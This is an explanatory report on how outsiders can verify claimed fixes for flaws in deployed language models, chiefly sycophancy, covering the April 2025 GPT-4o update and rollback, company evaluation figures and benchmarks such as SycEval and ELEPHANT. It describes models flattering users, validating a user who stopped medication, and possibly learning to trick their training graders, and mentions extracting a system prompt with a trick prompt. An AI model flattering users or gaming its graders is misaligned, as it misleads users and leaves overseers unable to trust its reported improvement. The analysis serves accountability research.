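# Verifying Claimed Safety Fixes in Deployed Language Models

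## What a claimed fix is, and how drugs are watched after approval

AI companies keep changing language models after release, and they sometimes announce that a change has reduced a particular flaw. Such an announcement is a claimed fix. Verifying it means finding out whether it is true without relying on the company's word. The outsiders who try to do this (researchers, journalists, auditors, regulators) seldom see the training process or real users' conversations, and the product can change again while they are testing it. Drug regulators face a related problem. They approve a drug on evidence from a limited number of patients, watch what happens once many more people take it, and sometimes have to judge whether a warning or a withdrawal did any good. Much, but not all, of that practice carries over to language models.

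One well-documented flaw is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or good judgement warrant. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Most agreed that bending to a user's stated position is sycophantic, but they were split over whether softened criticism and a reassuring tone are. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had reduced one kind of sycophancy while leaving another unchanged.

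### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and completed the release the next day. In the 25 April entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI promised a model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Many users noticed that the model flattered them. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes its reply to a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

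The dates of the repair come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon, Fortune reported, chief executive Sam Altman posted that all free users had the old version again and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day. For some hours, then, two people using ChatGPT could have reached different models.

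OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favour agreement. OpenAI believed that this signal, combined with changes involving memory and fresher data, had made the model more agreeable by weakening the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the ratings signal, so the cause is still only suspected.

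The public explanation had already changed once. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, first attributed the problem to the system prompt. Willison (2025) later updated *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* with OpenAI's confirmation that the suspect wording, an instruction to match the user's "vibe", was not the cause.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on a fixed set of prompts apart from live use, generally looked good, but none of those in the release process tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the existing version. This is a form of online measurement, which uses samples of real user traffic. Users preferred the responses of the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely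 to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked to the model at length, said that it felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

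A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had apparently pushed the model towards flattery in training, so adding users would have given a more precise measure of the same preference for flattery.

People complained about a deployed system, which is the model together with its system prompt, memory, routing and filters. They used it through the chat interface, the website or app where ordinary users talk to a model. Developers and most researchers send their prompts through the API, a programming interface, which may not reach the same system. When the April update came out, Neowin (2025) reported that it was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers. A researcher who ran a sycophancy test through the API that weekend would have missed the update and might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

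After the rollback, OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version with "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a version from late March, known internally as GG. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go further back because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sycophancy very probably did fall compared with the 25 April version, but OpenAI's announcement did not include a figure for how much remained.

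### Four ways to fix a flaw

OpenAI used two methods in two days for the April repair and has since used others. The methods differ in what they change and in how easily the company can reverse them, which matters when judging whether a fix will last.

A new system prompt is the quickest fix, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. OpenAI replaced the old text overnight with one that told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and it could have restored the old text just as fast. Outsiders learned the exact wording only because someone had extracted both versions from ChatGPT with a trick prompt. Willison, who published the comparison, described the change as a temporary workaround while the rollback went ahead. OpenAI does announce some prompt changes, such as the one it used in January 2026 to make the default personality of its model GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

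A rollback takes longer, about a day in the April case, and a company can reverse it in similar time by releasing the newer version again. OpenAI carried out another rollback in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A rollback can only restore the old behaviour, including its faults, and it loses the update's improvements.

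New training changes the model itself. On 3 October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately and respond better to them. Training is slow, and a company cannot switch off its effects separately from the rest of the model; it has to replace the model or train it again. Many experts think a real cure for sycophancy would have to come from training. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, said that fully addressing the problem would take "more substantial changes to how models are developed and trained". But later training can also unintentionally undo earlier training. OpenAI says this happened in April, when new reward signals weakened an existing safeguard.

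Routing changes which model answers without changing the models themselves. In the months before October 2025, OpenAI sent the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. With the October update, it began sending them to the retrained GPT-5 Instant instead if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT. A company can presumably reverse a routing rule about as fast as a system prompt. Because the October update included both a retrained model and a new routing rule, a user who got a better answer the following week could not have told which change was responsible.

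### How a drug is watched after approval

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of adverse effects from drugs on the market. It is necessary because the trials before approval are small. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* examined 492 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and found that 245 were approved after fewer than 1,000 patients had taken them. More than half of those 245 were orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases and so have few patients to recruit. The median for new substances fell from about 1,900 patients in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. For medicines that people take long-term, the international guideline calls for only 1,000 to 1,500 patients in total, of whom at least 300 must take the drug for six months and 100 for a year, according to *Number of Patients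 Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*.

Some arithmetic shows what trials of this size miss. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 10,000. The chance that a trial of 900 patients contains no case at all is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 900 times, or about 91%. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the trial would need roughly 30,000 patients. The same holds for a chatbot. With the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in April 2025, a harm that befell one user in 10,000 would have reached 50,000 people, and a small test before release could easily have contained none of them. (The April flattery was a different sort of failure. It was common enough for users to notice right away, and the tests missed it because they were not measuring it.)

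Monitoring therefore continues after approval. Patients and clinicians send in spontaneous reports, unprompted accounts of something that went wrong. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a similar system for AI, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Regulators can then learn of harms that nobody thought to list in advance. *The California Report* also warns that many events in medicine go unreported even where reporting is compulsory, and says that reports complement randomised trials and large studies but cannot replace them.

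A collection of reports can yield a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a possible problem and calls for investigation but doesn't prove the problem exists. Researchers then test the signal, for example by comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. If the harm looks real, the regulator acts, perhaps by adding a warning or taking the drug off the market. It tells doctors and patients what it has done, and then someone checks whether the action worked. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) divides this cycle into phases, from collecting information to monitoring the consequences of a decision.

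That last phase is the closest match to verifying a claimed fix. Suppose a regulator warns doctors against giving a certain painkiller to people with kidney disease. Confirming that the warning went out is easy, but finding out whether doctors stopped prescribing the drug to those patients is harder. Only a fall in kidney damage among those patients would show that the warning worked, and that is harder still to establish, since some may have switched to another painkiller with its own dangers.

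The April episode went through most of this cycle in a little over a week. OpenAI received complaints, treated them as a sign of trouble, acted, and explained itself in public. Outsiders could confirm part of the action because extracted system prompts showed that the wording had changed. But the changed prompt, like a mailed warning letter, was evidence only that action had been taken. The only evidence of its effect on users was a statement from OpenAI, which had also diagnosed the flaw and chosen the remedy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, also promised refined training, more guardrails and wider evaluations. Three months later, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. One of its open questions was "What testing was conducted to verify that these actions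 were successful?"

### The question for an outsider

What would an outsider need to see to believe that a flaw fell, by how much, for whom and for how long?

To believe that it fell at all, an outsider needs the same measurement of the deployed system before and after the change, and needs to know which version was measured each time. The choice of baseline can determine whether it appears to have fallen, as the difference between HH and GG shows.

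The size of the fall depends on prevalence, the share of responses, conversations or users in which the behaviour occurs. If prevalence was *p*₀ before the fix and *p*₁ after it, the relative reduction is 1 − *p*₁/*p*₀. A company could announce a drop from 40% of users to 20%, or from 0.2% to 0.1%, as "50% less". Among 500 million weekly users, the smaller drop would leave 500,000 people affected each week. An outsider therefore needs both *p*₀ and *p*₁. OpenAI may not have known *p*₀ for sycophancy in April 2025, because its release process did not include a sycophancy evaluation.

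An average can also hide failures in particular kinds of conversation. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations in which people wanted personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026. A fix could lower the overall rate without helping someone who asks a chatbot about a divine mission. It could also fail to help in long conversations. In October 2025, Stanford psychiatrists and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges, the director of the Stanford lab told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

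A fix may not last, because the product keeps changing. Between 22 January and 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the tone or style of its Instant models, and none of the notes included a figure for sycophancy. Commercial pressure can also work against a fix. In October 2025, after users had complained that GPT-5 was cold, Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Old versions are also withdrawn. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat the April 2025 comparison in the chat interface.

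## What AI companies have claimed and the evidence they gave

Three months after the April rollback, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) gave figures for a fall in sycophancy. A system card describes a company's tests and safeguards for a new model. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. It combined a fast model for most questions, gpt-5-main, with a slower reasoning model for harder ones, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI reported that it had trained both to be less sycophantic, and cited an offline evaluation and an online measurement as evidence.

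OpenAI tested for sycophancy offline with messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI called gpt-5-main "nearly 3x better" than GPT-4o, based on a 64% fall in the score. OpenAI also measured sycophancy online, in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less among paying users. OpenAI gave no online figure for gpt-5-thinking.

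The online result is the better evidence. An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so the two groups use ChatGPT in the same weeks and for much the same purposes, and a difference between them most likely comes from the model. OpenAI also counted sycophantic responses in this test, whereas its A/B metrics in April had recorded what users liked.

Even so, outsiders can't work out from the 69% figure how much sycophancy remained, because OpenAI did not publish the prevalence for either model. The offline scores don't settle this either, because OpenAI did not explain what 0.145 measures. It could be the share of responses judged sycophantic or an average severity score. If it is an average, a model that flatters everyone slightly could score the same as one that flatters one person in seven heavily.

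OpenAI also left out the sample size. If it had found 50 sycophantic responses among 1,000 from GPT-4o and 16 among 1,000 from GPT-5, the reduction would be 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 82%. With 100,000 responses from each model and the same rates, the interval would run from 66% to 70%. Without the counts, outsiders can't tell whether paying users gained more than free users or whether the difference between 75% and 69% is due to chance. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI does note which changes in its scores for disallowed content are statistically significant.

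OpenAI also did not define sycophancy in the card or give examples of responses that did and did not count as sycophantic. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues could not agree whether softened criticism counts, and readers cannot tell whether OpenAI counted it. OpenAI also did not report how often its sycophancy scoring matched human judgement, although it did so for factual errors. People independently checked factual claims that a grader model (a language model used to score another model's responses) had assessed, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. Whether or not 75% is good enough, statisticians can use such figures to correct a measured rate for the grader's mistakes.

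The baseline, "the most recent GPT-4o model", is vague too. OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering April version, so it presumably compared GPT-5 with a partly fixed model. That makes the fall in sycophancy more impressive, but it also means that no published figure compares GPT-5 with the version people had complained about.

### A score that doubled as a training reward

OpenAI also described how it had made GPT-5 less sycophantic. It ran the models on conversations representative of real use, scored each response for sycophancy, and used that score as a reward in training. This is a sensible way to reduce a behaviour, but it becomes a problem when the company then offers the same score, or a closely related one, as proof that the behaviour has gone.

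Suppose the grader reliably catches gushing compliments but often misses responses that quietly adopt the user's mistaken premise. Training then removes the compliments, but the quiet agreement stays, or even grows, because nothing penalises it. When the same grader scores the finished model, sycophancy seems to have almost vanished, even though a test for quiet agreement would find plenty. Testing with new prompts doesn't solve this because the fault is in the grader. The online measurement would have the same fault if OpenAI used the same grader there.

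In the card's discussion of deception, OpenAI warns that models may learn to "'trick' fallible graders" because success earns a high reward. But it did not disclose whether the grader that produced the 0.052 score was the one it had used in training. There is no evidence that GPT-5 had merely learned to please its grader, but the published figures can't rule it out.

The usual remedy is to keep part of the test out of training, and OpenAI has since done so for other flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in its jailbreak tests, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also built several of its alignment tests only after training had finished. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be another grader, or a panel of people, that had played no part in training.

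### The October 2025 claim about distress

OpenAI's next big claim concerned users in distress, and this time people judged the responses. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI said its 3 October update had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. It had measured the change in three ways and in three kinds of conversation.

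| Kind of conversation | Fall in poor responses in live traffic, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | Compliance on hard automated tests, 15 August version and 3 October version | Fall in poor responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% (630 responses) |
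| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% (507 responses) |

In the first row, compliance on the automated test rose by 65 percentage points and poor responses in traffic fell by 65%, but the match is a coincidence. Comparing the two columns requires converting compliance rates into failure rates. Failures on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The same calculation gives a drop of 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. One update therefore cut failures in conversations about psychosis and mania by 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the method.

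Much of the difference between the results from live traffic and those from the automated tests comes from the choice of conversations. Live traffic includes both easy and hard cases, while OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company warned that the tests' error rates do not represent average traffic.

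There is a further problem with choosing cases this way, which is that it flatters the new model. Imagine two models that each fail one prompt in ten, with no connection between the prompts they fail. Collect the ones that the first model fails and use them as a test. The first model now scores 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is better than the other. Some of the rise from 27% to 92% could have come about like this. OpenAI also ran two older self-harm tests on both versions, and there failures fell by only 47% and 44%. The comparison isn't decisive, because the October update was aimed mainly at the areas that the new tests cover, and larger gains there are what one would expect if it worked. (Neither of the older tests matches the 77% and 91% that OpenAI announced for self-harm on the same day, and it did not explain how the three are related.)

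The clinicians' figures are lower than those in the other two columns, although their different baseline should make them higher. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns start from the GPT-5 of 15 August. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Taking the two claims together, for every 100 poor responses from GPT-4o, the first GPT-5 would give at most 75, and the October version, with 65% fewer again, would give about 26. That would be a fall of 74% from GPT-4o, compared with the 39% the clinicians found.

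This calculation is rough because OpenAI may have changed its definitions between August and October. Still, the gap is too wide for the baseline to explain. The remaining explanation is that the clinicians saw hard cases and applied their own judgement. Under the automated measures, a response is poor if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to desired behaviour, which OpenAI also used to teach the model. A model's compliance with such guides can improve faster than psychiatrists' assessments of its responses.

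The clinicians' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. They agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each marked one response in five as undesirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). OpenAI did not publish the share of responses that the clinicians marked as undesirable, so it is unknown how much of their agreement was due to chance.

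The claim that the October version was better than its predecessors seems well supported. All three methods found an improvement, and the research group Transluce, which tested 77 model variants in 2026, also found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis. The size of the improvement is far less certain. OpenAI led its announcement with the 65 to 80% figure from live traffic, but 39 to 52% is probably the safer figure for the hardest conversations, which are the ones people worry about.

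### Claims since then

Anthropic made its main claim about sycophancy in December 2025, when it reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had each scored 70 to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1, both for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. In the test, one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test, another model grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades. The evidence is entirely offline, and Anthropic gave only relative scores, so the absolute rates are unknown. Anthropic already considered Opus 4.1's rate very low. Its most useful step for outsiders was to release Petri, a version of the test that anyone can run.

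Anthropic published a second test, on which its models did much worse. It took a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic and had the new models continue from the middle, as if the earlier replies had been their own. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributed these results partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes to excess, and had toned this down in Opus. If Anthropic had published only the first test, its claims would still have been true, but they would have given readers a very different impression of Opus 4.5.

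In April 2026, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported a rate of sycophancy in real traffic, which OpenAI had not given for its own sycophancy claim. Of a million conversations, about 38,000 were requests for personal guidance. The study found sycophancy in 9% of these and in 25% of those about relationships. A classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Outsiders can estimate the sampling error from the published numbers. About 12% of the guidance conversations, or some 4,500, concerned relationships, so if Anthropic graded them all, the 25% is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points, ignoring classifier mistakes.

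The evidence for the fix itself is weaker. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. That figure comes from an offline stress test, again built on conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong, and Anthropic did not give a corresponding figure for Opus 4.7 in traffic. Outsiders can't safely estimate the rate in traffic after the fix by applying the stress test's improvement to the earlier traffic rate. Anthropic also said it did not know how much of the reduction was due to the new training data.

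OpenAI's claims of May 2026 also rest on offline evaluations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation. OpenAI reported that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, it reported that its updates improved safe responses by 50% and 16%, respectively. It did not give the starting rates, so "improved by 50%" is ambiguous. From a base of 40%, it could mean a rise to 60% or to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, but OpenAI did not identify the graders.

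In the announcement of its *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI says that results in its cards come from offline tests unless it notes otherwise. In a partial exception, it estimated before releasing GPT-5.5 how often the model would produce disallowed content, using a sample that resembled real, de-identified traffic. For the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI simulated users holding long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and it reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on all three. It ran its main tests of challenging prompts without the product's safeguards, so those scores describe the model alone. The GPT-5 card had a section on sycophancy, but the Astra card has no heading for it in its chapters on model safety, health and alignment.

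Later that September, OpenAI released a test that outsiders can use, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Open tests like this one and Petri let other people repeat a company's measurement on any model they can access, but they can't show how often a behaviour occurs among real users. Of all these claims, only OpenAI's two from 2025 include a decrease in the behaviour, measured in live traffic.

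### The critics and the companies' reasons

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, responded to the October figures within days in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. OpenAI had reported, for example, that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adler objected that OpenAI had left out the earlier figures needed to show whether things had improved. He asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other safety matters.

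The objection is fair, although the numbers Adler had in mind would not establish whether the fix worked. They count users in distress, and that count could rise simply because more troubled people start using ChatGPT. An outsider needs to know how ChatGPT's responses to these users have changed over time. OpenAI gave one comparison of those responses between two versions, as a ratio.

Three former US consumer protection officials, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, made a broader case on Georgetown Law's site (2025) a week after the announcement. They wrote that OpenAI had not explained why it chose its three categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, had not described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, and had not committed to updating the figures regularly. They also questioned how independent its clinicians were. They said occasional blog posts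 with "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" were not enough, and they wanted consistent criteria and measurements over time. Their proposals for compulsory disclosure go well beyond this. Anthropic's two tests of Opus 4.5 show why self-selection is a serious complaint, since a company that runs several tests can nearly always find one that went well.

The companies have reasons for what they leave out, and the first is that the events are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of a million messages would contain about 100 of them, while a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Small changes in the detector can therefore change the result a great deal. This is a good reason to add offline tests of hard cases, as OpenAI did, and to publish the margin of error, which OpenAI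 did not do. Rarity hardly applies to sycophancy, which Anthropic found in one in eleven guidance conversations.

Changing definitions are the second reason. In October 2025 OpenAI warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones", and the Astra card carries a similar warning. Companies should replace bad definitions, and tests stop distinguishing between models once every model passes them, but the critics read this as evasion. A company can still make a comparison by running the old model on the new test, as OpenAI did for the 15 August version of GPT-5. In a later card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI compared four successive Instant models on one set of tests. Their scores for self-harm were 0.836, 0.936, 0.884 and 0.878. By August 2026 OpenAI was listing dated updates of a single model side by side.

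Those four numbers are the kind of record Adler and the Georgetown authors asked for, though they cover only offline tests. A company that published only the first change, a 61% drop in failures, could have announced a fix, but failures rose again over the next two models and reversed about half of that drop. OpenAI can produce such a series at any time, but outsiders can't once it has withdrawn the older models.

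Privacy is the third reason. Anthropic relied on automated graders so that its staff would not have to read private conversations, and checked by hand only a small number that users had agreed to share. Privacy explains why a company does not publish conversations, and partly explains why it knows less than one would like about its grader's accuracy. It does not explain why a company would leave out a sample size or a definition, since neither reveals anything about users. For now, most of the public evidence comes from the companies' own reports. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbot interfaces, notes how little else is public about how chatbots behave with hundreds of millions of people.

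### What a checkable claim has to state

A company could provide everything on the following list. Nearly every item has appeared in at least one of these documents, though no single claim included them all.

- **Behaviour:** a definition that a stranger could apply, with examples of borderline responses.
- **Versions:** the two versions compared, with dates, and whether the test covered the bare model or the deployed system.
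- **Rates:** the prevalence before and after, and whether it is a share of responses, conversations or users.
- **Sample:** how many were examined, how they were chosen, and the margin of error. If the company picked test cases because the old version failed them, it should state that too.
- **Grader:** who or what judged the responses, how often it agrees with people, and whether the company also used it in training.
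- **Other results:** every test of the same behaviour that the company ran on the new version, including those that went badly.
- **Repeat:** the date of the next measurement, and a promise to rerun the old version if the definition changes.

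## Choosing what to measure

An outsider checking a claimed fix must first decide which behaviour to count. This is hard for sycophancy because the word covers at least three behaviours. A model can praise the user's work or character more than they deserve. It can abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees. It can also withhold warranted criticism by hedging, offering comfort, or accepting a premise it should question.

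Training can change one of these behaviours without changing the others. Ye and colleagues describe work by Vennemeyer and others, who adjusted a model's agreement and its praise separately by intervening on its internal representations. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 examined open capitulation on checkable facts, 12 examined open praise, and only one dealt with quieter kinds of deference, such as holding a user's work to a lower standard. Outsiders therefore have the most tests for capitulation on facts, although people complained mainly about flattery in April 2025.

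### How SycEval and ELEPHANT keep score

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models yield on questions of fact. It put mathematics problems and medical questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and then contradicted their answers. The rebuttal argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. *SycEval* counted a change of answer in either case as sycophancy, calling a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive".

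Fanous and colleagues found sycophancy in 58.19% of cases. In 43.52% of cases the model changed to a correct answer (progressive), and in 14.66% it changed to an incorrect one (regressive). About three quarters of the sycophancy they counted was therefore progressive. The models may have changed their answers for a bad reason, since a model that gives in to any objection will sometimes give in to a sound one. But a user who corrects a chatbot's arithmetic wants it to change its answer.

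*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models withhold criticism. It defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face" too much, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A grader model (GPT-4o) judges separately whether each response validates the user's feelings or perspective, hedges instead of giving clear guidance, or accepts the user's framing without challenge, scoring 1 for yes and 0 for no. Where human replies to the same prompts exist, the benchmark subtracts the human score from the model's and averages the differences. A validation score of 0.50 then means that the model validated users 50 percentage points more often than people did.

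Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice. On average, the models validated the user in 72% of responses, compared with 22% for people. They hedged in 84% (people, 21%) and accepted the user's framing in 88% (people, 60%). Validation is often the right response to someone asking for advice, so the benchmark also includes 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all of these posts, the forum had decided that the poster behaved badly.

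A fourth measure accounts for the possibility that a model has different moral standards from Reddit's. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts, presented each from both sides, and asked the models for a verdict on each version. A model with any consistent standard should side with one party. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of conflicts.

Both benchmarks use very short exchanges, so they probably understate the problem. Ye and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's study of real conversations, sycophancy occurred in 18% of those where the user pushed back and 9% of the rest.

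### Why Gemini came out both worst and best

On SycEval, Gemini had the highest overall rate of sycophancy (62.47%) and ChatGPT the lowest (56.71%). On ELEPHANT, Gemini was the least sycophantic model and GPT-4o was among the most. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference in the behaviour being measured, since a company can train a model not to give in on facts while other incentives push it to please people who ask for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues also see the reversal as a sign that different types of sycophancy don't correlate in any simple way.

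They may well be right, but the reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini's high total on SycEval came mostly from progressive changes. It had the lowest rate of regressive changes of the three models, 9.25%, so if only harmful changes count, Gemini did best on both benchmarks. The two teams also tested different versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro on SycEval and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on ELEPHANT. Fewer than six points separated first from last in SycEval's ranking, a gap that the test's wording might explain. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that moving the instruction about output format changed how often models gave way, and that such a detail can change which model looks more sycophantic.

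Gemini's good result on ELEPHANT also needs qualifying, because much of its apparent frankness was a tendency to blame people whether or not they were at fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, also included 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had found blameless. When asked for a one-word verdict, Gemini wrongly cleared only 18% of the people at fault, while GPT-4o cleared 52%. But Gemini also wrongly blamed 47% of the blameless, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Across all the posts, GPT-4o agreed with the forum slightly more often, at 72% to Gemini's 68%. The paired conflicts don't detect this tendency to blame, because the score counts only the cases in which a model clears both sides, so a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score of zero.

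### What changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5

ELEPHANT also provides an outside check on OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. The table lists the scores Cheng and colleagues obtained through the API, with GPT-4o first and GPT-5 second. Lower scores mean less sycophancy.

| Prompts | Validation | Hedging | Accepting the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.78, 0.32 | 0.34, 0.22 |
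| Posts by people at fault | 0.76, 0.45 | 0.87, 0.25 | 0.34, 0.41 |
| Statements resting on doubtful assumptions | not scored | not scored | 0.34, 0.45 |
| Conflicts told from both sides | 0.69, 0.47 | 0.60, 0.14 | 0.74, 0.81 |

(The first two rows compare the models with people. The third uses 50% as its baseline, and the fourth gives the share of conflicts in which the model did the same thing for both sides.)

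GPT-5 validated less and hedged much less on every prompt set where Cheng and colleagues measured these behaviors. It accepted the user's framing more often on three of the four sets, by 7 to 11 points, which is more than sampling error would normally produce. Overt praise seems to have fallen as well. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations in ChatGPT with a simulated user and rated the intensity of praise on a scale up to 3. The mean rating was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

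OpenAI's claim holds for praise, validation and hedging, but not for taking a user's premise as given. Cheng and colleagues tested the GPT-4o of November 2024, which predates the version people complained about, so their comparison differs somewhat from OpenAI's. With the 50% baseline added back, GPT-5 went along with about 95% of the statements that rested on doubtful assumptions, compared with about 84% for GPT-4o. Accepting premises was also the hardest of these behaviours to remove when Cheng and colleagues tried to train them out of a small open model.

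### Less sycophantic, or just more stubborn?

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on any test of yielding, but it would also ignore valid corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked whether models that yield less to users also learn less from good information. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly unaided. To each question they added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option, and they varied the source of the endorsement: the user, the user's friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool.

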